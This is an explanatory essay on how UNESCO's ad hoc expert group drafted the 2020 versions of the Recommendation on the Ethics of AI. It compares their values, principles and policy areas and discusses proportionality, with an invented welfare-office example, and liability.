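# The UNESCO Expert Group's First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2020)

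## How the draft was written and how it is organised

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of non-binding norms for how governments should steer the development and use of AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first text online in the spring of 2020 and revised it that September after a public consultation. Both versions have been called the "first draft", although they differ in structure and in many clauses.

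A UNESCO Recommendation is weaker than a treaty but carries some procedural obligations. In a Recommendation, the General Conference, UNESCO's highest governing body, "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them through their own laws or by other means. States do not ratify it. UNESCO asks them to report, generally every four years, on the measures they have taken, according to *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the background paper it gave the experts (the "working document" from here on). Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) described a text that states can apply on a "voluntary" basis.

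### The mandate

In August 2018 UNESCO's Director-General asked COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, for a preliminary study of AI ethics. COMEST is a panel of independent experts that advises UNESCO. A working group extended to include three outside specialists completed the study in 2019. The group considered AI mainly in relation to UNESCO's own fields (education, science, culture, communication and information) and gave separate attention to peace, Africa, gender and the environment. From existing conventions and literature it drew twelve general principles: human rights, inclusiveness, flourishing, autonomy, explainability, transparency, awareness and literacy, responsibility, accountability, democracy, good governance, and sustainability. Nearly all of these have a recognisable counterpart among the headings of the 2020 draft, but democracy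 does not.

The study went to UNESCO's Executive Board. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019) gives the Board's reasons for going further. Board members observed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all applications of AI. Many thought a Recommendation would do more than list principles, because it would help states to intervene where AI affects culture, education or science, and its reporting duty would spread good practice. Members were wary of duplicating the work of other UN bodies, and they wanted African countries and experts from developing countries to take part.

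In November 2019, the General Conference agreed that it was "timely and relevant" to prepare a standard-setting instrument in the form of a Recommendation (40 C/Resolution 37, quoted in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting*, 2021). It invited the Director-General to submit a draft at its next session, in 2021, and wanted enough rounds of consultation between governments. The original proposal was for these rounds to be held face to face, which the pandemic soon ruled out.

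### The expert group

Director-General Audrey Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) in March 2020. Its 24 members came from all UNESCO regions and served in their individual capacities, as UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz stressed in the Internet Governance Forum session *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). They elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair. She already sat on COMEST and an African Union panel on emerging technologies, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*.

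Some of the group's independent experts had worked closely with governments or the UN. Golestan (Sally) Radwan, one of four vice-chairs, was an adviser to Egypt's minister responsible for AI. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel focusing on Ethics* reported that Gill, another member, had run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and then led an international project on digital health. The other vice-chairs were Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and Sang Wook Yi was rapporteur.

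The experts worked online for six weeks, from late March to early May, in working groups under six coordinators. UNESCO's web page on the process, *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, also records joint discussions from 20 to 24 April. More than 40 observers from member states, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations attended and sent the experts written comments. Governments therefore had some influence from the start, but UNESCO left the content and structure of the draft to the experts and reserved the final wording for negotiation among states.

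Radwan later told the Internet Governance Forum that the drafting was hard because a global text has to be general enough for every country to accept and specific enough to be useful, which she considered incompatible. She compared Finland, with 5.5 million people and full literacy, to Egypt, with 100 million people of whom about 70% can read. Training 1% of the population in AI means training 50,000 people in Finland and a million in Egypt, many of whom would first need to learn to read. To address this, the experts added a "readiness assessment" in September, a method for establishing where a country stands before asking what it should do next.

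### What the working document proposed

The experts started from a UNESCO working document dated 10 April 2020, which contained a provisional outline, a list of sources and tables of principles from other frameworks. It suggested three foundational values: respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment (which, UNESCO argued, other frameworks neglected). The values would be preconditions. Principles would spell them out for narrower areas of concern, and policy actions would turn the principles into steps a government could take. The outline had empty slots for ten principles and five policy actions.

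UNESCO told the experts that the difficulty lay in clarifying what the principles meant and making them work in practice, where many existing guidelines were too vague to help. Finding principles was not difficult, it said, because many lists already existed and largely overlapped. Its suggestions included an ethical impact assessment and company ethics officers with the power to veto projects. The experts' draft includes both, but its ethics officer oversees assessments and audits and has no veto.

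The experts departed from UNESCO's outline in other ways too. UNESCO had hoped for a short text, and its outline had 45 numbered paragraphs. The experts' first version had 111, with twice the proposed number of values and more than twice the number of policy actions. This is reasonable evidence that they really were free to change the structure.

### Two texts, one name

The confusion over names began before any text existed. In the working document, UNESCO called the planned spring text the "first draft" and the planned September revision the "second draft". On 27 April 2020, UNESCO (2020) announced that the experts had started work on the "first draft". The UN's High-Level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) sent the group joint comments from UN bodies that summer, and its *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* also used that name for the spring text.

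UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May. The revision of 7 September is titled *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Since "first draft" could refer to either, the names "the May version" and "the September draft" are clearer. The distinction matters when quoting, because some of the best-known wordings are in only one of the texts. For instance, the September draft has the headings "Environment and ecosystem flourishing" and "Proportionality and do no harm", where the May version has "Protection of the Environment" and "Proportionality".

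Both texts have the same eight chapters, from scope and aims through values, principles and policy to monitoring and final provisions, but the content of the middle chapters changed.

| | May version | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered paragraphs | 111 | 141 |
| Values | 6: human dignity; human rights and fundamental freedoms; leaving no one behind; living in harmony; trustworthiness; protection of the environment | 4: respect, protection and promotion of human dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms; environment and ecosystem flourishing; ensuring diversity and inclusiveness; living in harmony and peace |
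| Principles | 12 in two groups. Group 1 (8): "for human and flourishing" (so worded); proportionality; human oversight and determination; sustainability; diversity and inclusiveness; privacy; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance. Group 2 (4): fairness; transparency and explainability; safety and security; responsibility and accountability | 10: proportionality and do no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration |
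| Action goals | 5: (I) ethical stewardship; (II) impact assessment; (III) capacity building for AI ethics; (IV) development and international cooperation; (V) governance for AI ethics | None |
| Policy actions or areas | 11 actions. Goal I: diversity and inclusiveness. Goal II: labour market changes; social and economic impact; culture and the environment. Goal III: ethics education and awareness; ethics research. Goal IV: ethical use of AI in development; international cooperation on AI ethics. Goal V: governance mechanisms; trustworthiness of AI systems; responsibility, accountability and privacy | 10 areas: ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

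The May draft divided its principles into two groups. Group 1 concerned the relation between people and AI systems, and group 2 concerned the properties of the systems themselves. This distinction was hard to maintain, with privacy in one group and security in the other. The experts later dropped it, and the September draft has a single list.

In September the experts no longer listed trustworthiness as a value, but treated it as an outcome that AI systems achieve if people put the principles into practice. They also removed the heading for the May principle on flourishing, but moved its clauses on quality of life and the care of vulnerable people into the value of human dignity.

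The policy chapter benefited most from the rewriting. In the May version, the goal named "impact assessment" covered jobs, culture and the environment, while the clause asking states to introduce impact assessments was under a different goal. The September draft opens its policy chapter with that clause. Gender also became its own policy area, with six paragraphs instead of the scattered mentions in May, though the experts never gave gender equality the stand-alone principle that UNESCO had argued for in the working document. Health, which had no policy action in May, received twelve.

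### Why there is no definition of AI

Neither text contains a fixed definition of AI. UNESCO had advised against one because researchers had produced competing definitions for decades without agreeing, the term's meaning shifts with context, and an authoritative definition might do harm. The experts added that any definition would have to change as the technology did. They preferred to describe the ethically relevant features of AI systems on which there is broad international agreement.

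UNESCO had offered the experts two definitions of AI as models. COMEST defined AI by its functions, as "machines capable of imitating certain functionalities of human intelligence", such as perception, learning or problem solving. The European Commission gave a minimal definition, a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, but UNESCO pointed out that one can imagine AI that does not need all three. The experts stayed close to COMEST's definition. In UNESCO's May version, AI systems are technological systems able to "process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with elements of learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. The September draft adds reasoning to that list.

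Under this description, both texts list the same families of methods: machine learning, machine reasoning (which includes planning, search and optimisation), and cyber-physical systems such as robots and networked devices. A scheduling program built on search and optimisation can therefore count as AI, as a neural network does. The experts also covered the whole "AI system life cycle", from research and design through use to disassembly, and in September they extended it to trade and financing. An "AI actor" is any person or organisation involved in at least one stage, including end-users.

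One change shows the experts becoming more careful about speculation, or perhaps only about philosophical claims. In May they wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' special sense of "experience and consciousness", but added that it did not yet do so. In September they replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and removed the qualification. In 2021 government negotiators reopened the description of AI systems, debated whether to call them technological or socio-technological, and settled the argument by deleting the adjective.

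### Consultation and adoption

UNESCO invited comments on the May version from June to August 2020. It counted more than 800 responses to an online questionnaire, more than 500 participants in regional and subregional meetings, and about 500 in workshops run by partner organisations, which together produced more than 50,000 comments. Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and Algora Lab, a research group in the same city, ran about 50 of the workshop activities. They counted 611 participants from 54 countries, according to the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI*, which is more than UNESCO's figure for all the workshops.

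The experts had about three weeks to review more than 2,000 comments per member, so they presumably relied on UNESCO's staff to sort and condense them. They began in mid-August, met online from 31 August to 4 September, and finished on 7 September. The totals show how many people took part, but very little about how much any one comment influenced the revision.

Still, the text changed between May and September. Feinholz credited the consultation with the draft's "very strong language", and some clauses did become stronger. On privacy, "should" became "must". In May, states were to "consider" developing an international legal framework for cooperation on AI; in September, they were to develop and implement one. But the language on certification became weaker. The May version asked states to consider certifying AI systems the way they certify medical devices, while the September draft describes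 certification as a form of "soft governance" and does not mention medical devices.

UNESCO sent the September draft to its member states and received written comments from 48 of them and two observers. Its staff incorporated the comments into a new text with eleven policy areas. Government experts negotiated this text online between April and June 2021. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation that November, on the 23rd according to Nepal News' *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) and on the 24th according to UNESCO.

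## Human rights, diversity and the environment as values

The experts meant the values to support the rest of the text. In May they defined values as "internationally agreed expectations of what is good and what is to be preserved", and in September as "motivating ideals". A value alone will rarely settle what an official should do about a particular AI system. Values are mainly useful for interpreting the principles, since the final provisions of the May version require readers to consider each principle in the context of the values.

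The UN bodies that commented through the HLCP thought six values were too many. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020) suggested a shorter list of values that did not overlap and were roughly similar in scale. The draft did contain overlaps. The experts had described dignity as the foundation of human rights but listed human rights as a separate value, and "leaving no one behind" covered much the same ground as a principle called diversity and inclusiveness. In September the experts merged both pairs and took trustworthiness off the list, leaving four values. This matched the UN bodies' request, but their comment may not have caused the change, since UNESCO had suggested only three values in its working document and the experts had thousands of other comments to consider.

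### How ethics relates to law

In May the experts wrote that values and principles help to shape laws and policies but are "not necessarily legal norms in and of themselves". The preamble gives a practical reason for having them. Technology moves faster than legislation, so officials may have to deal with a system that the law covers unclearly or not at all, and ethics can guide them in the meantime.

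In September, UNESCO's experts went further and called ethics a "dynamic basis" for evaluating and guiding AI, rather than equating it with law or human rights. A society might also reject a technology on that basis. But they required new legislation to comply with international human rights law, so ethics could add to legal duties but not excuse breaching them.

In the Rathenau Instituut interview *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, the group's chair, Ruttkamp-Bloem, defended starting from values. She argued that ethics is more dynamic than international law, which matters when a technology is changing quickly. She said this approach had also let the experts include ideas from outside Europe that a purely legal text would have missed.

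Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, considered the approach a mistake. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021), which discussed the later draft then under negotiation, GPD argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms in question, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also set out what states and companies must do about them. GPD argued that a new ethical framework is unlikely to win the same recognition from governments, and that offering one anyway suggests human rights law is inadequate, which helps governments that would prefer weaker standards.

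This worry applies to some clauses more than others. The September draft requires compliance with human rights law, so no government could honestly cite the draft as permission to ignore that law. But human rights law leaves governments many choices, and a government could use an undefined ethical term to justify almost any of them.

Government negotiators moved towards GPD's position in 2021. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published version of the adopted text, still calls ethics a "dynamic basis", but it omits the sentence distinguishing ethics from law and human rights, and the preamble's remark that ethics can help where legal norms are unclear or missing. The adopted preamble also puts legal frameworks and human rights ahead of ethics among the foundations of a framework for AI, where the September preamble had put ethics first. In August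 2021 GPD published a second assessment, also titled *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), and judged the final text more clearly grounded in human rights.

### Human dignity and human rights

In both drafts, dignity is the intrinsic worth of each human being and the basis of human rights. This worth does not depend on nationality, wealth, religion or opinion, so a government cannot use any of these to justify withholding rights. For example, officials who use an automated system to sort asylum applications owe a stateless applicant the same respect as a citizen.

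The May version had a single sentence on human rights, requiring AI to comply with international human rights law. The combined value in the September version has four paragraphs. Under it, no one should suffer physical, economic, social, political or mental harm at any stage of the AI system life cycle, and people who receive care from AI systems should never be treated as objects. Governments, companies and universities "must" respect human rights instruments. Technologies should also provide "new means to advocate, defend and exercise human rights", almost exactly the wording used by the UN Chief Executives Board's committee. This is the change to the values most likely to have come directly from the UN comments, but the committee had linked the idea to the Secretary-General's Call to Action, which the experts may have known themselves.

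In September the experts also revised the list of characteristics that have no bearing on dignity. They brought it closer to the wording of human rights treaties and added disability, age, indigenous origin and gender identity. Like the May list, the September list included ethnic origin but not race or colour. Negotiators added race and colour in 2021 but removed sexual orientation and gender identity, which now fall under "any other grounds" at most.

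The May preamble named the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the conventions on women, children and persons with disabilities. Surprisingly, it left out the convention on racial discrimination (1965) and the two 1966 covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. The covenants turned most of the Universal Declaration into binding obligations for the states that ratify them, and they contain the rights to privacy, free expression, work and health that AI often affects. The experts added all three treaties in September, after the UN committee had asked for more explicit references to human rights norms. Mentioning a treaty in a preamble creates no new duty, but it gives officials agreed definitions to work from.

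GPD's main complaint about the May version was its vague language. GPD (2020) wanted the experts to remove "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life", since none has a clear international definition, and to add a principle of "human rights respecting". The experts did not add the principle. They removed "moral values" from the preamble, but kept fairness as a principle and moved quality of life up into the value of dignity. Under the May version, people could define quality of life for themselves as long as no one suffered physical or mental harm or a loss of dignity. The September version added that the definition must not violate human rights. This gave the vague term a legal limit, but GPD still listed it among its concerns in 2021.

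Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, concentrated on privacy. Open Net's *Comments on the first version of a draft text of a Recommendation* (2020) contain three main requests:

- **More privacy instruments in the preamble.** Open Net proposed UN resolutions from 2013 and 2017, and data protection frameworks such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. These frameworks already govern AI whenever it processes personal data, even if they never mention it. The experts, who had cited a 2019 UN resolution on privacy in May, did not add them.
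- **A separate policy action on privacy.** The May version combined privacy with responsibility and accountability. The September draft has a policy area on data, in which privacy has a large part.
- **No "right to be forgotten".** Open Net argued that this right concerns information that is already public, so it does little for privacy and can restrict free expression. In countries with a colonial or dictatorial past, it could protect people responsible for injustices. The experts dropped the phrase but kept a right to have personal data erased. How far that meets the objection depends on whether a state lets people erase public information.

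The adopted text kept the combined value, in which dignity is the foundation of rights, and all three added treaties. Negotiators also added conventions on refugees and on discrimination in employment and education.

### Diversity, inclusion and gender

In May, under the heading "Leaving no one behind", a slogan of the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the experts called for action against discrimination, bias, digital divides and global inequality throughout the life cycle of AI systems. They also wanted people to be free not to use AI, and wrote in the preamble that no one should be left behind "who does not want to". This freedom is hard to protect once a government delivers benefits or medical care through an AI system, and neither draft specifies what alternative people should have.

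The separate principle of diversity and inclusiveness was one sentence long. In September the experts combined it with "leaving no one behind" to form the value "ensuring diversity and inclusiveness", and moved the clauses on discrimination and digital divides to the principle of fairness. The new value focuses on the active participation of all groups. The experts also warned in it that "any homogenizing tendency should be monitored and addressed". They did not explain the phrase, but a likely example from their policy clauses on culture is that automated translation and voice assistants may reduce the use of endangered languages and local dialects.

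The policy measures are more concrete. In May the experts asked states to make AI actors disclose and combat cultural and social stereotyping in their systems, whether it arose "by design or by negligence". They also asked states to prevent training data from reinforcing inequality, and to bring more women, people with disabilities and people of different ethnic backgrounds into AI development. The September revision kept most of this and gave extra attention to regions where data are scarce. However, the revised clause dropped a May proposal to let users report bias and stereotypes. This was a loss, because users are often the first to see how a system treats them.

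#### Low- and middle-income countries

UNESCO's working document had warned that Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Central Asia and small island states had too little part in the debate on AI ethics. Ruttkamp-Bloem gave the Rathenau Instituut two examples of the possible consequences. Self-driving car companies had people in West Africa label traffic data, in conditions she compared to sweatshops, for a technology they would never have access to. A digital doctor app introduced in Tanzania took almost two years to become useful because all its data came from the Global North.

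The UN committee thought the May version too general on this point and proposed equitable sourcing of training data, a fair distribution of the benefits, and a leading role for countries of the Global South in international AI governance. In September the experts called for more "participation and leadership" by researchers from poorer countries, and asked states to make it easier for people from those countries to travel to international discussions. They also called for efforts to overcome, and "never exploit", a lack of infrastructure, skills or laws. They gave the most technologically advanced countries an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced, which negotiators later softened to a "responsibility". The experts added no specific rule on equitable data sourcing, although Ruttkamp-Bloem's first example shows why one would be useful.

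#### Gender

UNESCO argued in the working document that treating gender as a kind of algorithmic bias was too narrow. An unbiased hiring program does nothing about the small number of women who develop AI or run AI companies, or about girls' access to education and training.

The experts wrote a policy area on gender instead of a separate principle. In it, they asked states to set aside public money for gender-related schemes, include a gender action plan in national digital policies, and consider gender in every ethical impact assessment. They listed gender gaps in pay, senior management, education, access to technology and unpaid care work, and wanted public funds to go to companies and programmes with clear gender representation. These measures are probably more useful to a ministry than another principle would have been. The UN committee had also stressed that gender, racial and ethnic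 biases are often intertwined, but the experts did not write a policy area on race and ethnicity.

The adopted text kept the diversity value, including the optional use of AI, but dropped the warning about homogenisation. It also kept the policy area on gender and strengthened it in one respect. According to Ruttkamp-Bloem's (2023) slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, states should keep AI from widening gender gaps and also "eliminate those gaps".

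### Living in harmony

The experts based "living in harmony", one of the six values in the May draft, on the idea that each person is part of a greater whole that is "diminished when others are diminished in any way". AI should therefore not divide people, turn groups against each other or threaten the coexistence of humans and nature. This covers harms that are hard to describe as a violation of any one person's rights, perhaps including a recommendation system that slowly makes two communities hostile to each other.

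Neither draft names a source for the idea. Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut that it came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy that she summarised as "I am because we are", in which denying another person's dignity means denying one's own. She said the part about living in harmony with nature came from Latin America and Asia. In her 2023 slides she also associated the bond among all humans with Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism. She chaired the group, so her account is good evidence of what the experts had in mind.

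Ubuntu fits somewhat awkwardly with the value of dignity because it makes a person's humanity depend on relations with others, while dignity treats each person as having worth individually. The two ideas mostly lead to the same conclusions about AI, which may be why the experts could use both without reconciling them.

Dorine van Norren, a Leiden University researcher who had coordinated UNESCO affairs in the Netherlands, studied the connection separately. During the consultations, she observed in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (van Norren, 2020) that Africa had so far had little part in designing AI algorithms. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2023), she presented Ubuntu as one of several worldviews that could widen the debate. Her work supports the case for including such ideas, but the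 evidence that the experts drew on Ubuntu comes from Ruttkamp-Bloem. Whether Ubuntu offers a practical framework for AI is disputed, and African governments' own AI policies rarely refer to it.

In September the experts renamed the value "living in harmony and peace" and called for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" that tends towards consensus. It is hard to see how a regulator would check for an uncalculated bond. The emphasis on consensus is more worrying, because a government could use it against people who disagree.

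Government experts had removed the word "harmony" by the time they approved their text on 25 June 2021. The heading in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". "Care for others" replaced consensus, and a new clause protects "freedom and autonomous decision-making". These changes reduce the risk to dissent, whatever the negotiators' reasons. The adopted text kept the greater whole and the bond of solidarity but expressed the idea positively: the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive".

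### Trustworthiness

In May the experts called trustworthiness a "socio-technical concept", one that depends on how people build and use a system as well as on the technology. Trust "has to be earned in each use context", so a good record in one setting does not justify trust in another. Ruttkamp-Bloem thought European discussions focused too much on robustness, safety and accuracy, and said trustworthiness also involves respect for users.

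In September, the experts made trustworthiness an outcome of the principles, on the condition that governments, companies, independent civil society and others monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle. The adopted text kept trustworthiness as an outcome but replaced this list with "relevant stakeholders as appropriate", which removed the explicit role for independent civil society.

### The environment

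UNESCO gave three reasons in the working document for making the environment a foundational value. First, humanity could not enjoy the benefits of AI without a liveable environment. Second, some societies see humans as part of nature, or even attribute agency to it. In 2017, for example, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal entity with its own rights. Third, international commitment to protecting the environment was growing, largely because of climate change.

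UNESCO also pointed out that the main AI methods process ever more data and therefore use more energy. The argument is sound, but UNESCO supported it with an unsound figure. It stated that "data extraction" consumes nearly 10% of the world's energy, citing a 2013 paper on the electricity consumption of consumer information technology, a much broader subject than AI.

Under "Protection of the Environment" in the May draft, the experts asked everyone involved in the life cycle of AI systems to follow environmental law, minimise climate risks, including carbon emissions from AI, and prevent the depletion of natural resources. They added that AI should be used to protect the environment. The policy chapter had one paragraph on the subject, in which the experts asked states to assess and reduce AI's environmental impact and to encourage applications in areas such as green energy and food production.

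The UN committee welcomed the value but doubted that "environmental well-being", the phrase used in May, covered biodiversity, animal welfare and food safety. In September the heading became "Environment and ecosystem flourishing", and animal welfare appeared in the preamble. The new policy area on the environment was also more demanding:

- **Assessment.** States should examine direct and indirect effects, including energy consumption and the extraction of raw materials for manufacturing AI technologies.
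- **Choice of method.** States should ensure that AI actors favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources, in line with the principle of proportionality.
- **Environmental uses of AI.** States should encourage these "when needed and appropriate", with the participation of local and indigenous communities.
- **Evidence.** States should develop requirements for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards help to justify its use.

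The last two points correct a weakness of the May version, where the experts seemed to assume that AI would help the environment. A system that uses a lot of energy but does little to help a forest harms the environment overall. But the experts set no limits on emissions and did not say how much energy use is too much.

The drafts don't make clear whether nature matters for its own sake. "Flourishing" suggests that an ecosystem has a good of its own, as do the references to animal welfare and to the interconnectedness of "all living creatures". But the only reason given under the September value is that the environment is an "existential necessity" for humanity and other living beings to enjoy the benefits of AI. This is UNESCO's first argument from April with other living beings added, and it makes nature a means to an end. Neither draft includes the Whanganui River, the best example of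 valuing nature for itself. Someone who holds that view would have a reason to object if a data centre threatened a wetland that no one used, while someone who values nature only for human use might not.

The adopted text kept the value, its policy area and the explanation in terms of "existential necessity". It added that people should protect ecosystem flourishing as well as recognise and promote it.

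## Proportionality, do no harm, and who is responsible

An official applying the values to a particular AI system would start with the principle of proportionality, which limits AI to what a legitimate aim requires. The clauses on responsibility would matter more if the system caused harm. The experts tightened both between May and September 2020, but the stricter proportionality test is hard to apply literally, and the division of responsibility is still unclear.

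### The three-part test

In UNESCO's May version, proportionality takes up two short paragraphs. The first limits everything in the life cycle of an AI system to what is necessary for a legitimate aim. The second is a test for choosing an AI method. The method should be "desirable and proportional" to the aim, should not have an "excessive negative infringement" on the values, and should suit the context.

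Each condition rules out a different mistake. A city that used facial recognition to find people who drop litter would fail the first, because the aim is too minor to justify the method. A system might serve an important aim and still fail the second by intruding too much on people's privacy. A hospital would fail the third if it used a tool on children that the developers had tested only on adults.

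The UN Chief Executives Board's committee asked the experts to explain the principle more clearly. The experts made it longer and stricter in September, and government negotiators changed it again in 2021.

| | May version | September draft | Text of 25 June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs justifying | Choice of AI method | Choice of AI method | Choice to use AI at all, and choice of method |
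| Aim | Any "given aim" | A legitimate aim | A legitimate aim |
| Effect on the values | No "excessive negative infringement" | No "negative infringement" | No infringement, and in particular no violation of human rights |
| Context | Appropriate | Appropriate, with "rigorous scientific foundations" | As in September |
| Possible harm | No rule | Risk assessment and preventive measures | As in September, with harm to rights, communities and society added |
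| Final human decision | No rule | In life-and-death decisions | Also where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse |

The "do no harm" part of the September principle calls for a risk assessment and measures to "preclude" harm wherever harm to people or the environment is possible. Almost any system could cause some harm, so the clause calls for assessing nearly every system, but it doesn't specify who should do this.

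The requirement of scientific foundations is probably the most useful addition. For instance, it would rule out software that supposedly detects lies from facial expressions, unless the seller had good evidence that it worked. Under the May test, a buyer could have called such a product proportionate without checking that it worked.

### Can a system avoid every infringement?

The experts deleted "excessive", which turned a limit on damage into a ban on any damage. No AI system could literally meet that standard. Every system uses energy, which affects the environment, and any system that processes personal data intrudes on privacy to some degree.

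The experts made the problem worse in another paragraph of UNESCO's September draft, where they accepted that there are "inevitable trade-offs" among the values and principles but wanted people to make these choices "without compromising other principles or values in the process". A trade-off means accepting less of one thing to get more of another. UNESCO's working document had given the example of a larger dataset, which can make a system less biased but reduces privacy. An organisation deciding whether to collect the extra data therefore has to compromise either privacy or fairness.

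Human rights lawyers distinguish interfering with a right from violating it. A police search interferes with privacy, but it violates the right only if it has no legal basis or goes further than necessary. If "infringement" means violation, an AI system that interferes with a right can still pass the test. But an official would then have to decide whether the interference was excessive, as under the May version, so the deletion changed the tone of the test more than its content.

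The UN committee had asked the experts to clarify how to handle trade-offs. It recommended human rights law and social dialogue as guides, and warned that ranking principles could hurt already vulnerable groups, such as migrants and children. The experts adopted both suggestions and added ethical deliberation, due diligence and impact assessment. This gives officials a procedure but doesn't indicate which value should take priority.

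UNESCO's text of June 2021 is better on this point. Negotiators replaced "inevitable trade-offs" with "tensions" that may arise, and removed the demand to compromise nothing. They also required any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This is essentially the lawyers' distinction. It does not settle conflicts that involve no human right, such as one between energy use and cultural diversity.

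### An invented example: the welfare office

As an invented example, suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 claims a month and has the staff to check 500 by hand. It is considering two ways to choose which claims to check. One is a machine-learning model that scores every claim using bank records, addresses, family circumstances and past dealings with the office. The other is a set of six published rules, such as flagging a claim if the stated income does not match tax records. In a trial, 200 of the 500 claims the model picked contained errors, compared with 170 of the 500 the rules picked.

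Finding incorrect claims is a legitimate aim. The model finds 30 more a month than the rules do, but it requires the bank records of 10,000 people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Officials applying the May test could reasonably disagree about whether that is excessive. The model is harder to justify under the general limit on necessity, because the rules find most of the same incorrect claims with much less data.

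Read literally, the September ban on infringement does not help the office choose between the model and the rules, because both violate it. The rules do so because they use income and tax records.

The demand for scientific foundations is more helpful. The office's old records show errors only in claims that staff decided to check. If staff checked some neighbourhoods more often, the model will learn to flag those neighbourhoods. To find out whether the model detects errors, the office would have to check a random sample of claims. The rules need checking too, since a rule that flags several claims from one address would mostly flag poor families in crowded housing.

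Context matters in welfare because many claimants have no savings, so even a short delay can leave them unable to pay rent. The UN committee used welfare as an example of how accurate algorithms can still have "highly discriminatory effects" in the wrong context, such as when automated decisions keep people in need from talking properly to a case worker.

The drafts therefore favour the rules in this case, as does the experts' preference for methods that use less data and energy. UN News (2021) reported that the adopted text kept this preference. In the working document, UNESCO had gone further and suggested that it may sometimes be better not to use AI at all.

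### Who counts as an AI actor

The experts assigned responsibility to "AI actors", which the May draft defined as those who "play an active role" in the AI life cycle. The OECD had used the same phrase in its 2019 principles.

In the September draft, anyone involved in at least one stage of the AI life cycle counted as an AI actor. Since financing had become one of the stages, a bank that lends money to an AI developer would probably qualify. In a later clause, the experts listed insurers and lawyers among the AI actors whom states should consult on new norms.

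States became AI actors as well as regulators. In the example, the government would buy and run the screening system and also write the rules for it, which is a conflict of interest. The September draft partly addresses this by asking for independent data protection authorities, independent courts, and public bodies to oversee the purchase of AI systems in sensitive fields, including welfare.

Under a wide definition, a company cannot escape responsibility by saying that it only supplied the data or only ran the finished system. The UN committee also wanted accountability to extend past the early stages, with continued monitoring and a clear point at which to retire or rebuild an outdated algorithm. The drawback of a wide definition is that it includes nearly everyone, so it does little to identify who should be liable for a mistake.

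### Dividing responsibility

Both drafts say it must always be possible to trace ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company or a ministry, although the May draft used "should" instead of "must". The experts also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property, sign contracts and be sued. If a court could hold a program liable, its owner might leave victims with a claim against something that had no money.

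Negotiators kept the clause against giving AI systems legal personality by a strong consensus. According to UNESCO's report on the negotiations, Japan commented that states should keep the discussion open, because there was no international agreement and the matter might become relevant later. The adopted text still rules out legal personality, as Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* noted.

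The basic rule guarantees that somebody is responsible, but it doesn't identify who. UNESCO had warned the experts about this in the working document, where it listed four meanings of "responsibility" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. It considered two important for the Recommendation: causing a result and bearing the consequences (liability). One person can cause a result while another bears the consequences, so UNESCO advised the experts to make clear which meaning they intended. The experts used "responsibility and liability" together and never fully separated them.

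Suppose the welfare office chooses the model, which wrongly flags a claim, and a family goes two months without money. The supplier's engineers built the model, the office relied on it, a case worker approved the result and the ministry paid for the system. The claimant, who filled in the online form, is arguably an end-user. All of them are AI actors, so holding any of them liable, even the claimant, would satisfy the rule that liability must be attributable to "AI actors".

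The experts left the division of liability to national law and asked states to introduce or clarify liability frameworks. That is defensible in a non-binding text for countries with very different legal systems, but they could have offered a general criterion, such as control over the system or the ability to prevent the harm. In 2021 negotiators added that liability should correspond to each actor's "role in the life cycle". This protects the claimant but does not settle how the supplier and the office should divide liability. A sensible national law might make the office answerable to the claimant and let it recover the money from the supplier, since the claimant cannot know whose mistake it was.

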